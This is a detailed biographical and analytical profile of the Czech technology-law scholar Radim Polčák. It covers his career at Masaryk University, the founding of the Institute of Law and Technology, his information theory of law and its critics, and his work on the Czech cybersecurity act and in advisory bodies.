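# Radim Polčák: career, work and views of a Czech scholar of technology law

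## Who is Radim Polčák, and what has he built at Masaryk University?

Radim Polčák is a Czech legal scholar at Masaryk University in Brno. He works on the law of information and communication technologies (ICT law), which covers data protection, the liability of online services, electronic documents and cybersecurity. He also teaches and writes about legal theory. The university's current staff page, *prof. JUDr. Radim Polčák, Ph.D*, lists two positions. He is vice-rector for development, legal and information technologies, and so belongs to the small group that runs the university under its rector. He is also a professor at the Institute of Law and Technology (the Institute), the Faculty of Law unit that specialises in ICT law.

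He no longer heads the Institute, though older profiles still list him as its head. One is an interview on the Czech legal portal epravo.cz, *10 otázek pro … Radima Polčáka* ("Ten questions for Radim Polčák"), which is undated but evidently from the spring of 2020, when the description was correct. Matěj Myška, an intellectual property lawyer who has worked at the Institute since 2010, took over in 2024, according to Wolters Kluwer's *O autorovi / autorech*, the notes on contributors to a textbook that he and Polčák wrote with a dozen colleagues. Masaryk University's page on Myška, *doc. JUDr. Matěj Myška, Ph.D*, also lists him as department head.

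### Degrees and titles

Czech academics write their titles before and after their names, and each title in "prof. JUDr. Radim Polčák, Ph.D." required a separate procedure. Polčák completed all of them at Masaryk University, and the 24 July 2026 version of his CV on the university's website lists them in order.

He earned his *magistr* (Mgr.) in law, the ordinary Czech master's degree and the basic professional qualification for lawyers, in 2002. In 2003 he added the JUDr. in commercial law, a title graduates earn by passing a further "rigorous" examination after the master's degree. Although the abbreviation looks like a doctorate, the CV lists both titles at level 7 of the European Qualifications Framework, which is used to compare qualifications between countries. Polčák completed his Ph.D., the research doctorate one level higher, in 2005, also in commercial law.

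Polčák then completed his habilitation in the theory of law. Habilitation is the procedure by which a Czech scholar becomes a *docent*, or associate professor, through a thesis and a public defence. His CV dates it to 2012, the year he applied (2 April), gave his public lecture (14 November) and went before the faculty's scientific board (4 December). The procedure ended with his appointment early the next year, and Masaryk University's register of academic procedures lists it as closed on 1 February 2013. Zdeněk Kühn, Jan Hurdík and Ján Matejka reviewed the thesis, and the five-member board included Pavel Holländer of the Czech Constitutional Court.

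A full professorship takes longer and requires appointment by the president. Polčák's case opened on 15 July 2020, also in the theory of law. He gave a public lecture in March 2021, and the scientific boards of the faculty and then the university considered his case that October and November. President Miloš Zeman then signed the decrees of 83 new professors from Czech universities, according to Masaryk University's *Twelve new MU professors appointed by president*. Polčák was one of the twelve from Masaryk. The university closed his case on 7 June 2022.

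### From commercial law to legal theory

Polčák's first two postgraduate titles are in commercial law and his last two are in legal theory. This is largely because he joined the faculty's department of legal theory as an assistant in March 2003, two years before he finished his doctorate in commercial law.

His publications from those years applied commercial law to the internet and information networks. In 2005 he published an article in the journal *Obchodní právo* ("Commercial Law") that defined and classified unfair competition on the internet, with examples of practices that rely on undue enticement of customers or on parasitism (free-riding on someone else's business). A second article that year dealt with aggressive forms of unfair competition online. He also wrote about the Microsoft case and the abuse of a dominant position in information networks, a domain-name dispute over "portofhamina.com",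 and a German Federal Court of Justice ruling on the unauthorised redirection of internet connections.

Alongside these papers, Polčák wrote about more basic questions in a 2004 article, "Cyberspace: new challenges for legal theory" (in Czech), and a conference paper from the same period, "Why norms in Cyberspace?". The two subjects are closely related, because anyone who wants to apply a national rule on unfair competition to a website has to decide whether the rule reaches that website. Polčák addressed the reach of law on the internet in a longer article of 2007. He also kept writing about unfair competition after he changed departments. "Stone Roots, Digital Leaves", a long English article on Czech unfair competition law in the internet era, came out in 2008.

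When epravo.cz asked Polčák for his greatest professional success, he chose a moment after a talk at the Karlovy Vary lawyers' conference, when his former supervisor, Professor Hajn, came up to congratulate him. He said he could not imagine a greater success than recognition from a teacher. He named Professor Vladimír Čermák as the person who had influenced him most. A Czech national symposium is named after Čermák, and Polčák has sat on its steering committee. Polčák seems to have had a taste for theory even as a student, when his favourite subject was Roman law, which he liked for its logical system and clear institutions. He later learned that what universities have taught as Roman law since the late nineteenth century is largely an artificial teaching construct, but this did not bother him.

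### Posts, and the vice-rectorship

Polčák's CV lists only one full-time job outside the university, as a lawyer for the South Moravian Region, the regional authority based in Brno, from October 2002 until the end of February 2003. He started at Masaryk on 1 March 2003 and has since been assistant professor, senior assistant, associate professor, head of the Institute, vice-rector and professor.

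Polčák has made short teaching visits abroad throughout this period. He taught at Aberystwyth in Wales every year from 2005 to 2009, at Pécs in Hungary three times in the same years, in Rotterdam in 2008 and in Galway in 2011. He was a visiting professor at DePaul University in Chicago in the first half of 2012 and taught at Bond University in Australia in 2017. He has taught at Göttingen in Germany every year from 2015 to 2025 except 2020. He has been a senior research fellow of the Haifa Center for Law and Technology in Israel since 2025. For six months from October 2017, he advised the European Commission.

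In 2019, Martin Bareš, a neurologist, became rector and chose Polčák, then head of the Institute, as vice-rector for legislation, information technologies and corporate relations (Masaryk University, *Martin Bareš appointed MU rector by the Czech president*). A Czech rector chooses the vice-rectors after hearing the opinion of the academic senate, which staff and students elect from among themselves. On 16 September 2019, 37 senators voted for Polčák, one voted against and one abstained (Masaryk University, *238. schůze Akademického senátu Masarykovy univerzity*, 2019). None of the other six candidates got more than 35 votes.

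His portfolio changed a year later, when the vice-rector for development, Vladimír Žítek, resigned. Polčák took over most of Žítek's work, including the management of strategic and development projects, while a new colleague took over corporate relations. Masaryk University's *Two new vice-rectors to join MU leadership* describes the changes, and the senate's minutes of early November, Masaryk University's *Zápis a usnesení AS MU ze dne 2. listopadu 2020* (2020), already list him under his present title.

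Bareš won a second term in April 2023, with 51 of 55 votes, and kept Polčák on as a vice-rector. Masaryk University's press release *Masarykova univerzita by měla mít dvě nové prorektorky* (2023) also announced Polčák's promotion to statutory deputy from 1 September 2023, which would make him the vice-rector first in line to stand in for the rector. The senate backed him in September with 40 votes from the 41 members present, according to the university's *272. schůze Akademického senátu Masarykovy univerzity* (2023). His present appointment belongs to the rector's current term, which ends on 31 August 2027.

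Much of the job involves funding and construction. Polčák's CV names him as "project principal" of four large development projects with budgets totalling about €209 million. The largest is the MUNI BioPharma Hub, with €171 million from the Recovery and Resilience Facility, the European Union's post-pandemic recovery fund. Bareš described it to the senate in September 2023 as a major extension of the university campus in Bohunice, a district of Brno, with people from several faculties and the research institute CEITEC on its steering group. The next largest, MUNI4students, had €16 million from the Czech education ministry. Polčák also chairs the university's information technologies board and heads its legislative board. In the first weeks of the coronavirus crisis, he was part of the team behind a volunteering scheme, munipomaha.cz. He told epravo.cz that the organisers had hoped for a few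 dozen students and had more than four thousand volunteers in under two weeks.

His honours come mostly from the legal profession and the security community. The Czech Union of In-House Lawyers named him Lawyer of the Year for technology law in 2012, and the Czech Bar Association and the justice ministry named him Lawyer of the Year for ICT law in 2013. The National Cyber and Information Security Agency gave him an honorary award in 2022, and he entered the Czech Cybersecurity Hall of Fame in 2023. In 2025 he received a book award and the Randa Silver Medal of the Czech Lawyers' Union.

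### How the Institute arose

In 1991, before it had ICT law as a field, the law faculty in Brno opened a study room with seven AT/286 personal computers, a text editor and three legal databases. *Právo a technologie* ("Law and Technology"; Myška, 2019), a short history of the field at the faculty, begins with this room. Myška was deputy head of the Institute when he wrote it, so it is a friendly insider's account, but it is also the most detailed one, and its dates mostly agree with other records.

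Danuše Spáčilová was the first to teach the subject, starting in 1994. Her courses covered information law and legal information systems, which then mainly meant how lawyers find statutes and judgments in a database. From autumn 1998, the faculty split the material into three courses in legal informatics. The first was a general introduction to computing. The second was compulsory and covered legal databases and how to search them. The third, an elective for older students, added technology law, with topics such as copyright in the digital environment, domain names and cybercrime.

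Myška dates the systematic development of research to 2003, when Polčák joined the department of legal theory. The first Cyberspace conference took place that October. Specialised master's courses began in 2004, including one on normative systems in cyberspace, and a course on private ICT law followed in 2006. From 2005 these activities ran under the name Workgroup for Law and ICT. According to the Bulgarian website netlaw.bg, the group aimed to build a full set of master's courses, coordinate international research, and supply legal expertise to public and private technology projects.

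The group worked with foreign partners from the beginning. It formed an informal alliance, the Vienna Group, with Andreas Wiebe in Vienna and Zsolt Balogh in Pécs, and universities in Bratislava, Trnava and Wrocław later joined. In 2006 the alliance held a summer school of European intellectual property and ICT law in Brno. The school moved from country to country until 2011, when it settled at Reichenau in the Austrian Alps. That same year the partners turned the alliance into a formal body, the European Academy of Law and ICT. These ties probably explain some of Polčák's travel, since Pécs was Balogh's university and Wiebe later moved to Göttingen.

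The working group became a department largely because of a grant from the European Social Fund. The grant paid for a project, led by Polčák, to expand the teaching of law and technology, including at bachelor's level. More courses required more teachers, and on 1 June 2009 the department of legal theory hired two new assistants, Jaromír Šavelka and Libor Kyncl. Myška joined on 1 January 2010, and the Institute opened that year as a separate unit of the faculty.

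In *About Institute of Law and Technology*, the Institute describes itself as the country's first professional workplace for research and teaching in advanced technology law. netlaw.bg makes nearly the same claim for the 2005 working group. The two claims are compatible because the Institute is that working group with formal status and a larger staff. 2005 is the better date for the start of organised work on ICT law in Brno, and 2010 for the founding of its own institution.

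Myška divides the Institute's work into four areas: legal informatics, the theory of ICT law, private ICT law and public ICT law. Polčák's own field was theory, where Myška credits him with developing what he calls the information theory of law. Younger colleagues led the other areas. Jakub Harašta concentrated on legal informatics and Myška on private law, including software, data and intellectual property. Harašta, Jakub Míšek and others shared the work on public law with Polčák, on topics from personal data to cybercrime. With the work divided this way, the Institute no longer depended on one person's publications by 2019.

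### The conference, the journals and the teaching programmes

The Cyberspace conference is the oldest of the Institute's regular events. The department of legal theory organised the first one, on 27 October 2003, together with the media studies and journalism department of the Faculty of Social Studies. Because of that partnership, lawyers share the programme with psychologists, philosophers, sociologists and scholars of religion who study life online. Polčák has been its general chair from the start. A second conference, České právo a informační technologie ("Czech Law and Information Technologies"), began in 2009 for a national audience. Polčák chaired it until 2017, and Myška runs it now.

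Each conference has its own journal. The organisers of Cyberspace first published its papers in proceedings, which they replaced in 2007 with a peer-reviewed, English-language journal, the *Masaryk University Journal of Law and Technology*. Polčák was its editor-in-chief and wrote the opening article of the first issue, "The Law and The Art of Complexity". The *Revue pro právo a technologie* ("Law and Technology Review") followed on 1 November 2010. It was the first Czech journal devoted to the field, and it publishes the papers from the national conference. Both journals are free to read online. The English journal is also indexed in Scopus, a large international citation database, where scholars who don't read Czech can find it.

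Polčák's roles at the two journals have been honorary since 2015. He is an honorary member of the editorial board of the *Masaryk University Journal of Law and Technology* and honorary chair of the board of the *Revue*. Harašta has edited the *Journal* since 2018. František Kasl has edited the *Revue* since 2022, after five years as deputy editor, according to Wolters Kluwer. The Institute's staff list, *Members of the Institute*, lists both Kasl and Myška as editor-in-chief of the *Revue*, but the entry for Myška is most likely out of date.

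The teaching began with master's courses. A doctoral programme in ICT law admitted its first students in 2013, and the faculty offers it full-time or part-time, in Czech or English. Before that, doctoral students writing about electronic contracts or about privacy and radio-frequency tags had to enrol in legal theory. Polčák has headed the doctoral programme's committee since 2015. He also ran the LL.M. in ICT law, a postgraduate course for practitioners that opened in 2017 and, according to Myška, was very popular with commercial lawyers. The staff list still shows Polčák in charge of the LL.M., but his July 2026 CV lists this among his past posts.

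Two assistants joined the staff in the summer of 2009, a notable expansion at the time. The staff list now includes 35 people, 20 of them doctoral candidates.

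## What do his main books argue about law and information?

According to Myška, Polčák's information theory of law appears in three books: *Právo a evropská informační společnost* ("Law and the European Information Society", 2009), *Internet a proměny práva* ("The Internet and the Transformations of Law", 2012) and *Information Sovereignty* (2017, with Dan Jerker B. Svantesson). The theory treats law as information that organises a society.

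Polčák takes the idea from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines, which the American mathematician Norbert Wiener founded in the 1940s. Viktor Knapp, a leading Czechoslovak legal scholar, had already published a book on cybernetic methods in law in 1963. The invasion of 1968 ended free inquiry of this kind, and by the end of the 1970s the field had shrunk to the technical problem of finding legal documents with a computer. Pavel Holländer tells this history in his preface to the 2009 book, which he presents as a return to Knapp's starting point.

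### Information as the opposite of disorder

The theory begins with entropy, the physical measure of disorder. Systems left alone tend to lose their organisation. Polčák's example is a properly poured glass of beer, which loses its order as it goes flat. Life seems to do the opposite. Individuals die, but life as a whole keeps reproducing and adapting, and Polčák, following Wiener, says it does so through information. Information is therefore negative entropy, a measure of how organised something is.

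Organisms obey the second law of thermodynamics and keep their own order by increasing the disorder around them, so Polčák goes too far when he writes that life is exempt from it. Little in his legal theory depends on this, because he claims only that information has the same organising role among people, not that thermodynamics governs societies. He argues that a society adapts more easily if it creates and distributes information, and tends to fall apart if it lacks it.

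This definition is stricter than everyday usage because a message counts as information only if it leaves the recipient better organised. Polčák sorts messages using David Hume's distinction between what is and what ought to be. Statements describe facts and are true or false, while rules prescribe conduct and are valid or invalid. A true weather forecast is information because it helps people dress for the day. A false one makes bad decisions more likely, so Polčák calls "false information" a contradiction in terms, though he says he will keep using such phrases.

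Rules are harder to assess, because a parliament can pass and publish a valid rule that makes society more disordered. Judging whether a rule informs requires looking at its content, and legal philosophers have never agreed on what standard to apply. Some look to morality, some to economic results, and strict positivists such as Hans Kelsen to formal validity. Polčák treats this dispute about legitimacy as one about the quality of information, but he does not settle it. Nobody can measure the "social entropy" of a contested statute, so the theory is more useful for asking whether a law works than for finding out.

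Polčák's account of law as information is useful for showing where law fails to reach people. He follows a law from public demand through the politician, the drafter, parliament, the official collection of laws and the judge to the person whom the judgment binds. Each processes information from the one before. In his account, the weakest stage is the Czech Collection of Laws, which at the time printed mainly amendments, in order of date. A few professionals learned from it what was new, but hardly anyone else could have learned their duties from it, although the law presumes that everyone knows them.

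Although his theory is cybernetic, Polčák rejects the hope, held by Soviet legal scholars of Knapp's day, that machines would apply the law. Such machines need statements that are simply true or false and rules that simply apply or don't. Courts work mostly with probabilities, and with claims like "I am a faithful husband". Legal principles are not simply valid or invalid, and settled case law binds Czech courts only in that they must give reasons for departing from it. Polčák compares law with chess, which has 64 squares, 32 pieces and an exact definition of winning. In law, nobody knows the number of pieces or the size of the board, and the aim is for justice to win.

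### When does a network need law?

Polčák distinguishes organisation from regulation. Regulation means that an authority issues norms, whatever their effect, so it can produce disorder. Anarchy means only that there is no authority, so an anarchic system can be well organised. His example is an anthill, where each ant handles very little information, yet the colony divides its labour and distributes supplies better than most companies do. He therefore argues that a large system has to be judged by how the whole behaves over time.

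Polčák sees the early internet as an orderly anarchy and compares it with Ovid's golden age, when people kept faith without laws or judges. He takes seriously John Perry Barlow's 1996 *Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace*, in which Barlow told governments to stay away. Barlow argued that internet users had agreed to no social contract with any state and could solve their own problems, and that states could not enforce their laws online. Polčák replies that law is legitimate where self-organisation has visibly stopped coping with a problem, such as child pornography or online banking fraud. He does not think it is enough to say that the law applies because a statute provides for it. In his view, anyone who wants to regulate other online activity has to show the need for it.

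### Code as law, and the reply to Lessig

The American constitutional lawyer Lawrence Lessig argued in *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* that software regulates behaviour alongside law, social norms and the market. Polčák accepts most of this. He calls the technical rules of a network "definition norms", because they define the environment in which people act, and their makers "definition authorities". Such authorities include telecoms operators, software companies and, in a small way, anyone who sets up an e-mail filter.

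Polčák calls these rules norms because somebody wanted the code to be as it is. He takes this test from the Brno economist Karel Engliš, who argued with Kelsen between the wars about whether purpose belongs to the world of facts or the world of norms. Kelsen held that purpose is only causation read backwards, as when we say that the heart beats in order to circulate the blood. Engliš replied that a purpose requires someone to want the result. Although code is a norm in this sense, users experience it as something like a law of nature. A driver can ignore a speed limit and risk a fine, but users other than hackers cannot post a word that a filter deletes.

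This gives definition authorities considerable power, which users hand over without much thought. Polčák made this point about Facebook and Skype as early as 2009. He also observed that a discussion forum's obscenity filter could just as easily delete "freedom" or "democracy".

Polčák disagrees with Lessig about what to do. Lessig wrote that people can build cyberspace to protect fundamental values or to let them disappear, with no middle ground. Polčák (2007) doubts this in *Code and Complexity*. One reason is that, in his view, nobody can write such values into code. Fairness, freedom and equality have no precise definitions, and people recognise them case by case, whereas code consists of exact instructions and cannot express metaphor. A programmer can block particular activities that people agree are a threat, but any definition of the threat will be incomplete, and whether its faults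 protect or damage the value is mostly luck.

Polčák's second reason is that nobody needs to, because basic values emerge by themselves when people communicate freely, even if they talk only about the weather or soap operas. In his view, only lawmakers, code architects and other social powers endanger these values, so the remedy is to keep those powers in balance and leave the exchange of information unconstrained. He calls this "pretty optimistic".

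The first reason is better than the second, although his appeal to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a result about formal systems of arithmetic, is only an analogy. But the first reason doesn't fully answer Lessig's point. A designer can decide whether a service keeps or deletes old messages without having a definition of privacy, and either choice affects privacy. Polčák partly concedes this by listing code architects among the dangers. He and Lessig agree that code can harm basic values, but differ on whether to trust designers to protect them.

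### The 2012 book and its reviewers

Polčák repeated his optimism about free communication in *Internet a proměny práva*. In *Polčák R. Internet a proměny práva*, a long review for the journal *Právník*, Jan Hurdík (2013) quotes him as saying that communication produces tendencies towards equality, decency, order and solidarity. Hurdík objects that, as a general rule, this does not match reality. He adds that Polčák softens the claim in the next sentence, saying only that free communication makes room for such values to develop.

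The book's main thesis is that information technology changes the outward form of law but not its foundations. Polčák calls the constant part "root information" and connects it with a human longing for peace and stability. He argues that a legal system succeeds to the extent that it grows from this root. Hurdík points out that Polčák admits to reaching this conclusion by intuition, which makes it hard to verify. Hurdík suggests that Hegel would have offered a logical route. Past a certain quantity, even good information causes disorder, the disorder prompts new organising information, and the cycle repeats. Relying on intuition is a serious difficulty for the book, because any change in the law could then be said to leave the foundations intact.

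Hurdík also objects to Polčák's view that engineers should develop technology first and that law should respond afterwards to how people use it, because the law would then always lag behind harmful uses. He finds the foreign sources almost exclusively English, and some remarks about the communist period dismissive and unsupported by argument. His review is very favourable overall, but he taught at the same faculty and had reviewed Polčák's habilitation thesis, so his objections are probably more informative than his praise. The other review, Tomáš Hülle's *Radim Polčák: Internet a proměny práva*, appeared in the Institute's own *Revue*. Hülle writes that Czech readers had lacked a good book on information technology law for several years.

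Hurdík also criticizes how Polčák treats the liability of internet service providers for what their users post. Masaryk University's list of Polčák's publications includes a 2009 article on the subject in the journal *Právní rozhledy*. Providers matter to his theory because they are definition authorities. The 2012 book treats their liability as "objective", meaning that it does not require fault, with exemptions that depend on whether the provider knew that the content was illegal. Hurdík finds this only loosely connected to the classical concepts of civil law and warns of problems in court, for instance over who has to prove what. Part of this criticism applies to the legislature rather than to Polčák, since the knowledge test comes from the EU's Electronic Commerce Directive of 2000.

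### Why nobody can own information

The theory's legal consequences are clearest in Polčák's (2016) article on property, *Informace a data v právu* ("Information and Data in Law"). It starts with Grigory Potemkin, who is said to have built sham villages in Crimea to show Catherine the Great how well her subjects lived. Officials can obey an order to do everything they can for the people's welfare, but an order that the people be well off may be impossible to carry out, and then officials put up a façade. Polčák thinks lawmakers do something similar when they treat information as a thing.

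Polčák argues that information is a process that occurs when data enter a particular system in particular circumstances. An observer can detect it only by comparing the system at different times. Data are static, and by themselves they neither inform nor confuse anyone. This view corrects his 2009 book, which equated information with true statements. By 2016 he accepts that the truth often does harm and that a lie sometimes helps. The theory is now more consistent, because the effect on the recipient decides every case, but predicting what will count as information is harder.

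He then borrows Knapp's distinction between the purpose of a legal relationship and the thing it concerns. Information can only be the purpose, and to achieve it the law has to regulate how people use data. His favourite illustration is a case almost a century old, in which an actress posed for mildly risqué photographs for a respectable society magazine. The publisher licensed them to a much less respectable men's magazine, and she won an order stopping publication. The data were the same in both magazines and only the effect on her reputation differed, so the court protected her reputation by banning one use of the photographs.

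A Czech Supreme Court decision of October 2014 applies the same logic to damages. Courts had been calculating the damage from illegal film sharing by multiplying the number of downloads by the shop price of a disc. The Supreme Court instead required proof of the profit actually lost. Polčák approves, because it is unrealistic to assume that everyone who downloaded a film for free would otherwise have bought it at full price.

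It follows that ownership is the wrong model for data too. The owner of a physical thing can hold it, use it, take its fruits, dispose of it or destroy it. Data can exist in any number of copies, so these powers make sense only where someone has total control, either because the data are inseparable from their carrier or because strong encryption locks them. Even then, owning the carrier or the decryption tool is enough. Otherwise, a person has only those rights to use data that a statute or contract creates, and merely producing the data creates none. Polčák makes fun of law firms whose e-mail footers ask the wrong recipient to "return" the message, which would require cutting out individual electrons. The sensible request is to delete it and not use it.

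His main opponent here is the Czech intellectual property scholar Ivo Telec, who has written that information can be a thing in the legal sense. Polčák suspects that Telec means data, in which case part of their disagreement is over terminology. The remaining question is whether anyone can own data. Polčák's best argument on that question is that data can be copied without limit, and this argument does not depend on cybernetics.

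### What the theory implies for data protection

Polčák thinks European data protection law mistakenly equates data with information, and he criticised it in a 2014 article, "Getting European data protection off the ground". In a footnote to the 2016 article, he says that data protection, unlike the older protection of privacy, does not work in practice.

Polčák argues that a law giving people control over their personal data protects the wrong object. Personal data are data that someone can attribute to a particular person, but the harm that person can suffer, such as a loss of privacy or reputation, comes from how the data are used. He sees a trace of ownership in the role of consent, which works rather like a sale, except that the individual agrees to processing instead of handing over goods. He would attach the strong rights to privacy, reputation and the public interest, and use those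 to determine which uses are lawful. He adds that the substantive exceptions in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law of 2016, already rest on this basis.

This is a good argument against treating consent as a sale. It is weaker against data protection law as a whole, since consent is only one of several legal grounds for processing under the GDPR. Data protection law is also largely preventive, and Polčák's own theory allows the law to act on an effect that has not yet happened, as it did for the actress, unless that effect is unlikely or impossible. His objection must then be to rules that apply however improbable the harm. He has since written the chapter on transparent communication with individuals in Oxford University Press's 2020 commentary on the GDPR.

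### From privacy to sovereignty

*Information Sovereignty*, published by Edward Elgar, combines Polčák's work on privacy with his work on the power of states. He wrote it with Svantesson, a specialist in internet jurisdiction at Bond University. They use the concept of information sovereignty to analyse control over information by both states and individuals, and the subtitle includes "data privacy", "sovereign powers" and "the rule of law".

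Polčák had already written about state power in the 2009 book, which has a long chapter on territory, including where an online crime takes place and where someone performs an online contract. In his preface, Holländer singles out the conflict between a universal cyberspace and national laws that stop at a border or apply only to certain people. The 2016 article links state power to rights over data. If such a right is a power to decide how others may use the data, then a person who invokes privacy and a state that restricts access to its records are making similar claims.

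### The textbook

*Právo informačních technologií* ("Information Technology Law") is a collective survey of the law in force (Polčák, Myška and colleagues, 2018). It begins with the method of the field and the question of which country's law applies online, then covers provider liability, rights to data and software, electronic documents, domain names, public sector data, privacy, electronic communications, cybersecurity and cybercrime. Each chapter describes the concept, the regulatory problem and how that problem developed before setting out the legislation. That order fits Polčák's view that lawyers should understand what a rule is for before they interpret it.

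Polčák is the lead author. The first edition had eleven authors, and the revised second edition of 2024 has fourteen and is 988 pages long. According to Wolters Kluwer's notes on them, not all are academics. Petr Hostaš and Jan Tomíšek are practising attorneys, Tomáš Lechner is a records-management consultant who also teaches, and Miroslav Uřičař spent 18 years as a legal manager at a large telecoms company.

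Myška wrote in 2019 that the book was meant to serve as the field's basic textbook. It was in use as one by that September, when *Právo na informace* (Míšek, 2019), the slides for a Masaryk course on information technology in public administration, listed it as basic reading. Myška and Míšek are both co-authors of the book, so this is evidence of its adoption in Brno but not at other law schools. The book was recognised outside the university in 2025, when the Karlovy Vary lawyers' conference gave the second edition its book award.

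## What has he done for Czech, European and international bodies?

Polčák's CV lists dozens of appointments outside the university, which have given him very different amounts of power. He helped prepare one important law, still reviews bills for the government, and helps decide appeals and domain-name disputes. In most of his other roles he could only advise, and it is hard to tell what effect his advice had.

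### The first Czech cybersecurity act

In October 2011 the Czech government put the National Security Authority (Národní bezpečnostní úřad), an agency that mainly dealt with classified information, in charge of cybersecurity. It gave the agency's director until 31 March 2012 to submit the outline of a law, and until the end of 2015 to build a national cybersecurity centre with a computer incident response team. Until then, according to the lecture slides *6. hodina Vznik ZKB* ("Lesson 6: The Origin of the Cybersecurity Act"), protection had been fragmented, and only classified systems had security standards. The government needed a statute because it wanted to impose duties on private companies as well as public bodies.

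Czech ministries often write a policy outline (*věcný záměr*) describing the problem and the main rules, which the government approves before they draft the bill. Národní bezpečnostní úřad's *Věcný záměr zákona o kybernetické bezpečnosti* compares the position in Hungary, Estonia and Poland. It proposes whom the law should cover, what the agency and the response teams should do, and how they should handle personal and traffic data.

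Polčák worked on this outline. Myška singles it out as a significant achievement among the Institute's expert work for Czech institutions but doesn't say which parts Polčák wrote. The agency issued the outline under its own name, so people outside the drafting team can't easily tell Polčák's ideas from those of the agency's officials. The outline is still the best evidence of his influence on legislation, because it led to an act.

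The government approved the outline in 2012, according to the computer magazine Chip (2015). The magazine wrote that the drafters had taken much more care than usual for Czech laws in this area, probably in part because no company had found a way to make enough money from this one. Parliament passed the act in 2014, and it took effect on 1 January 2015.

The act sorted organisations by how much harm a failure of their systems could do. Ordinary telecoms operators had to do little more than supply their contact details. Operators of important networks also had to watch for incidents and report them. The heaviest duties fell on operators of critical information infrastructure, such as the systems that control a power grid, and of important public-sector systems. They had to assess risks, introduce security measures such as access controls, keep documentation and report incidents. The National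 Security Authority could issue warnings and order operators to respond to a particular threat. In a serious crisis, its director could declare a "state of cyber danger" for up to seven days and extend it to thirty at most.

The act also divided the work between two response teams. The government team covered critical infrastructure and important public systems, and the national team covered other networks. CZ.NIC, the association that manages the .cz domain, was already running the national team provisionally under a memorandum with the interior ministry. The act's light treatment of ordinary operators fits Polčák's view that the state should show a need before it regulates online activity, but that doesn't prove the idea was his.

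In its cybersecurity strategy for 2015–2020, Národní bezpečnostní úřad counted the act as one of two milestones reached since 2011, along with the opening of the national centre in May 2014. Polčák later explained the law in a book with Stupka and Harašta (2016). He wrote the first five chapters, including those on the method of cybersecurity law and the basis of the legislation.

A new act replaced the first one in November 2025. It implements NIS 2, the EU's second directive on network and information security, according to a report on the bill by NÚKIB, the National Cyber and Information Security Agency. Many of the duties it imposes are familiar to organisations that the old act covered. According to epravo.cz's *Připravované změny v právu kybernetické bezpečnosti podle směrnice NIS 2*, the biggest change is that the act extends existing duties to many more organisations.

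### Was Czechia the first to legislate?

In July 2026 Polčák gave an interview to the Czech business news outlet e15, published as *Na nástup umělé inteligence nejsme připraveni, říká prorektor Masarykovy univerzity Polčák* ("We are not ready for the arrival of artificial intelligence, says Masaryk University vice-rector Polčák"). According to the summary at the head of the article, Czechia was the first EU country with cyber legislation, and the others took it as a model.

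Polčák was more cautious soon after the act took effect. In *Kybernetická bezpečnost jako aktuální fenomén českého práva* ("Cybersecurity as a Recent Phenomenon in Czech Law", 2015), he called the Czech Republic "one of the first" countries with comprehensive rules on national cybersecurity.

The 2015 version is right, but the 2026 version is too strong. In spring 2013, Hungary passed an information security act that covered state and local government and critical infrastructure. That December, France imposed security duties on operators of vital importance through a military planning law. The Czech act, which followed in the summer of 2014, was a separate, general law covering public bodies, private infrastructure and telecoms operators, so Czechia may have been first with a law of that kind. It certainly came before Germany's IT security act of 2015.

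The claim that others copied the Czech act is harder to check. The timing supports the claim slightly, since the government approved the Czech outline in 2012 and the European Commission proposed the first NIS Directive only in February 2013. But that directive, which the EU adopted in 2016, required every member state to introduce security and reporting duties, so later national laws would resemble the Czech act even if their drafters had never read it. To show copying, one would need a foreign bill or explanatory report that credits the Czech act.

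### The Legislative Council

Polčák has been a member of the Czech government's Legislative Council since 2022. The Council advises ministers on bills before they go to parliament. It checks whether each bill is necessary, clearly written and compatible with the constitution, international treaties and EU law. Two members usually report on each bill to the others.

Polčák kept his seat on the Czech government's Legislative Council (Legislativní rada vlády) after the parliamentary election of October 2025. The new justice minister, Jeroným Tejc, took over as chair on 16 December. The Council's annual report, *Výroční zpráva o činnosti Legislativní rady vlády za rok 2025*, lists Polčák among its thirty members on 31 December, still with his old title of docent. His July 2026 CV on Masaryk University's website lists the post as current.

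In 2025 the full Council cancelled 15 of its 21 planned meetings for lack of material, held one extra meeting and considered 12 drafts. It recommended approving eight, opposed two and did not finish considering the other two. In 2024 it had considered 36 drafts at 23 meetings. The Council attributes the fall to the end of the parliamentary term.

Specialised working committees examine most drafts, and the chair can then issue an opinion without calling the full Council. In 2025 the chairs issued 145 such opinions and the Council issued six. Polčák used to belong to the second committee for administrative law, which handled 105 drafts that year, more than any other committee, so his earlier seat was probably the busier one. The Council adopts its opinions collectively, so they don't show how far he changed any particular bill.

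### Appeals and domain names

Since 2023 Polčák has sat on the appeals committee of the National Cyber and Information Security Agency, which took over cybersecurity from the National Security Authority in 2017. An organisation can appeal against one of the agency's decisions, such as a fine, within the agency before going to court. Under Czech administrative law, the committee reviews the case and proposes an outcome, and the agency's director makes the decision. Most members of such a committee must be outside experts. Polčák previously sat on a similar committee for the transport minister.

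Through the committee, he helps review how the agency applies cybersecurity law, a field he helped to establish in Czechia. His influence there is limited because the director does not have to accept the proposal.

He has had more direct power in disputes over internet domain names. Wolters Kluwer described him in 2024 as an arbitrator for .eu and .cz names at the Arbitration Court attached to the Czech Chamber of Commerce and the Agricultural Chamber. ECTA, an association of European trade mark practitioners, also calls him a panellist for .eu disputes in its speaker profile, *Radim Polcak*. His July 2026 CV does not include the role, so it may have ended. The CV does list his past membership of an expert group that helped develop the policy for resolving .eu disputes.

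A typical dispute begins when a company finds that someone else has registered its brand as a domain name. The company files a complaint, the domain holder can reply, and a panel of one or three experts normally decides from the documents, without a hearing. The company must show that the domain is identical or confusingly similar to a name it has a legal right to, such as a trade mark. It must also show either that the holder has no right or legitimate interest in the name, or that the holder registered or used it in bad faith.

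Either of these is enough for a .eu name. Under the international procedure for .com names, a complainant has to prove both, so a .eu complaint is somewhat easier to win. A successful complainant can have the registration cancelled or, if eligible for a .eu name, take it over. The losing side can still go to court. The .cz procedure is much the same.

### Advice to the Commission and the Czech government

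From October 2017 to March 2018, Polčák was a Special Adviser to the European Commission on robotics and data protection policy. Special advisers are outside experts who assist the Commission, usually by working with one of its members, but cannot decide policy. Neither his CV nor Wolters Kluwer names the Commissioner he advised or describes his mandate beyond its subject. Věra Jourová, the Czech Commissioner for justice, was responsible for data protection at the time, so she is the most likely candidate.

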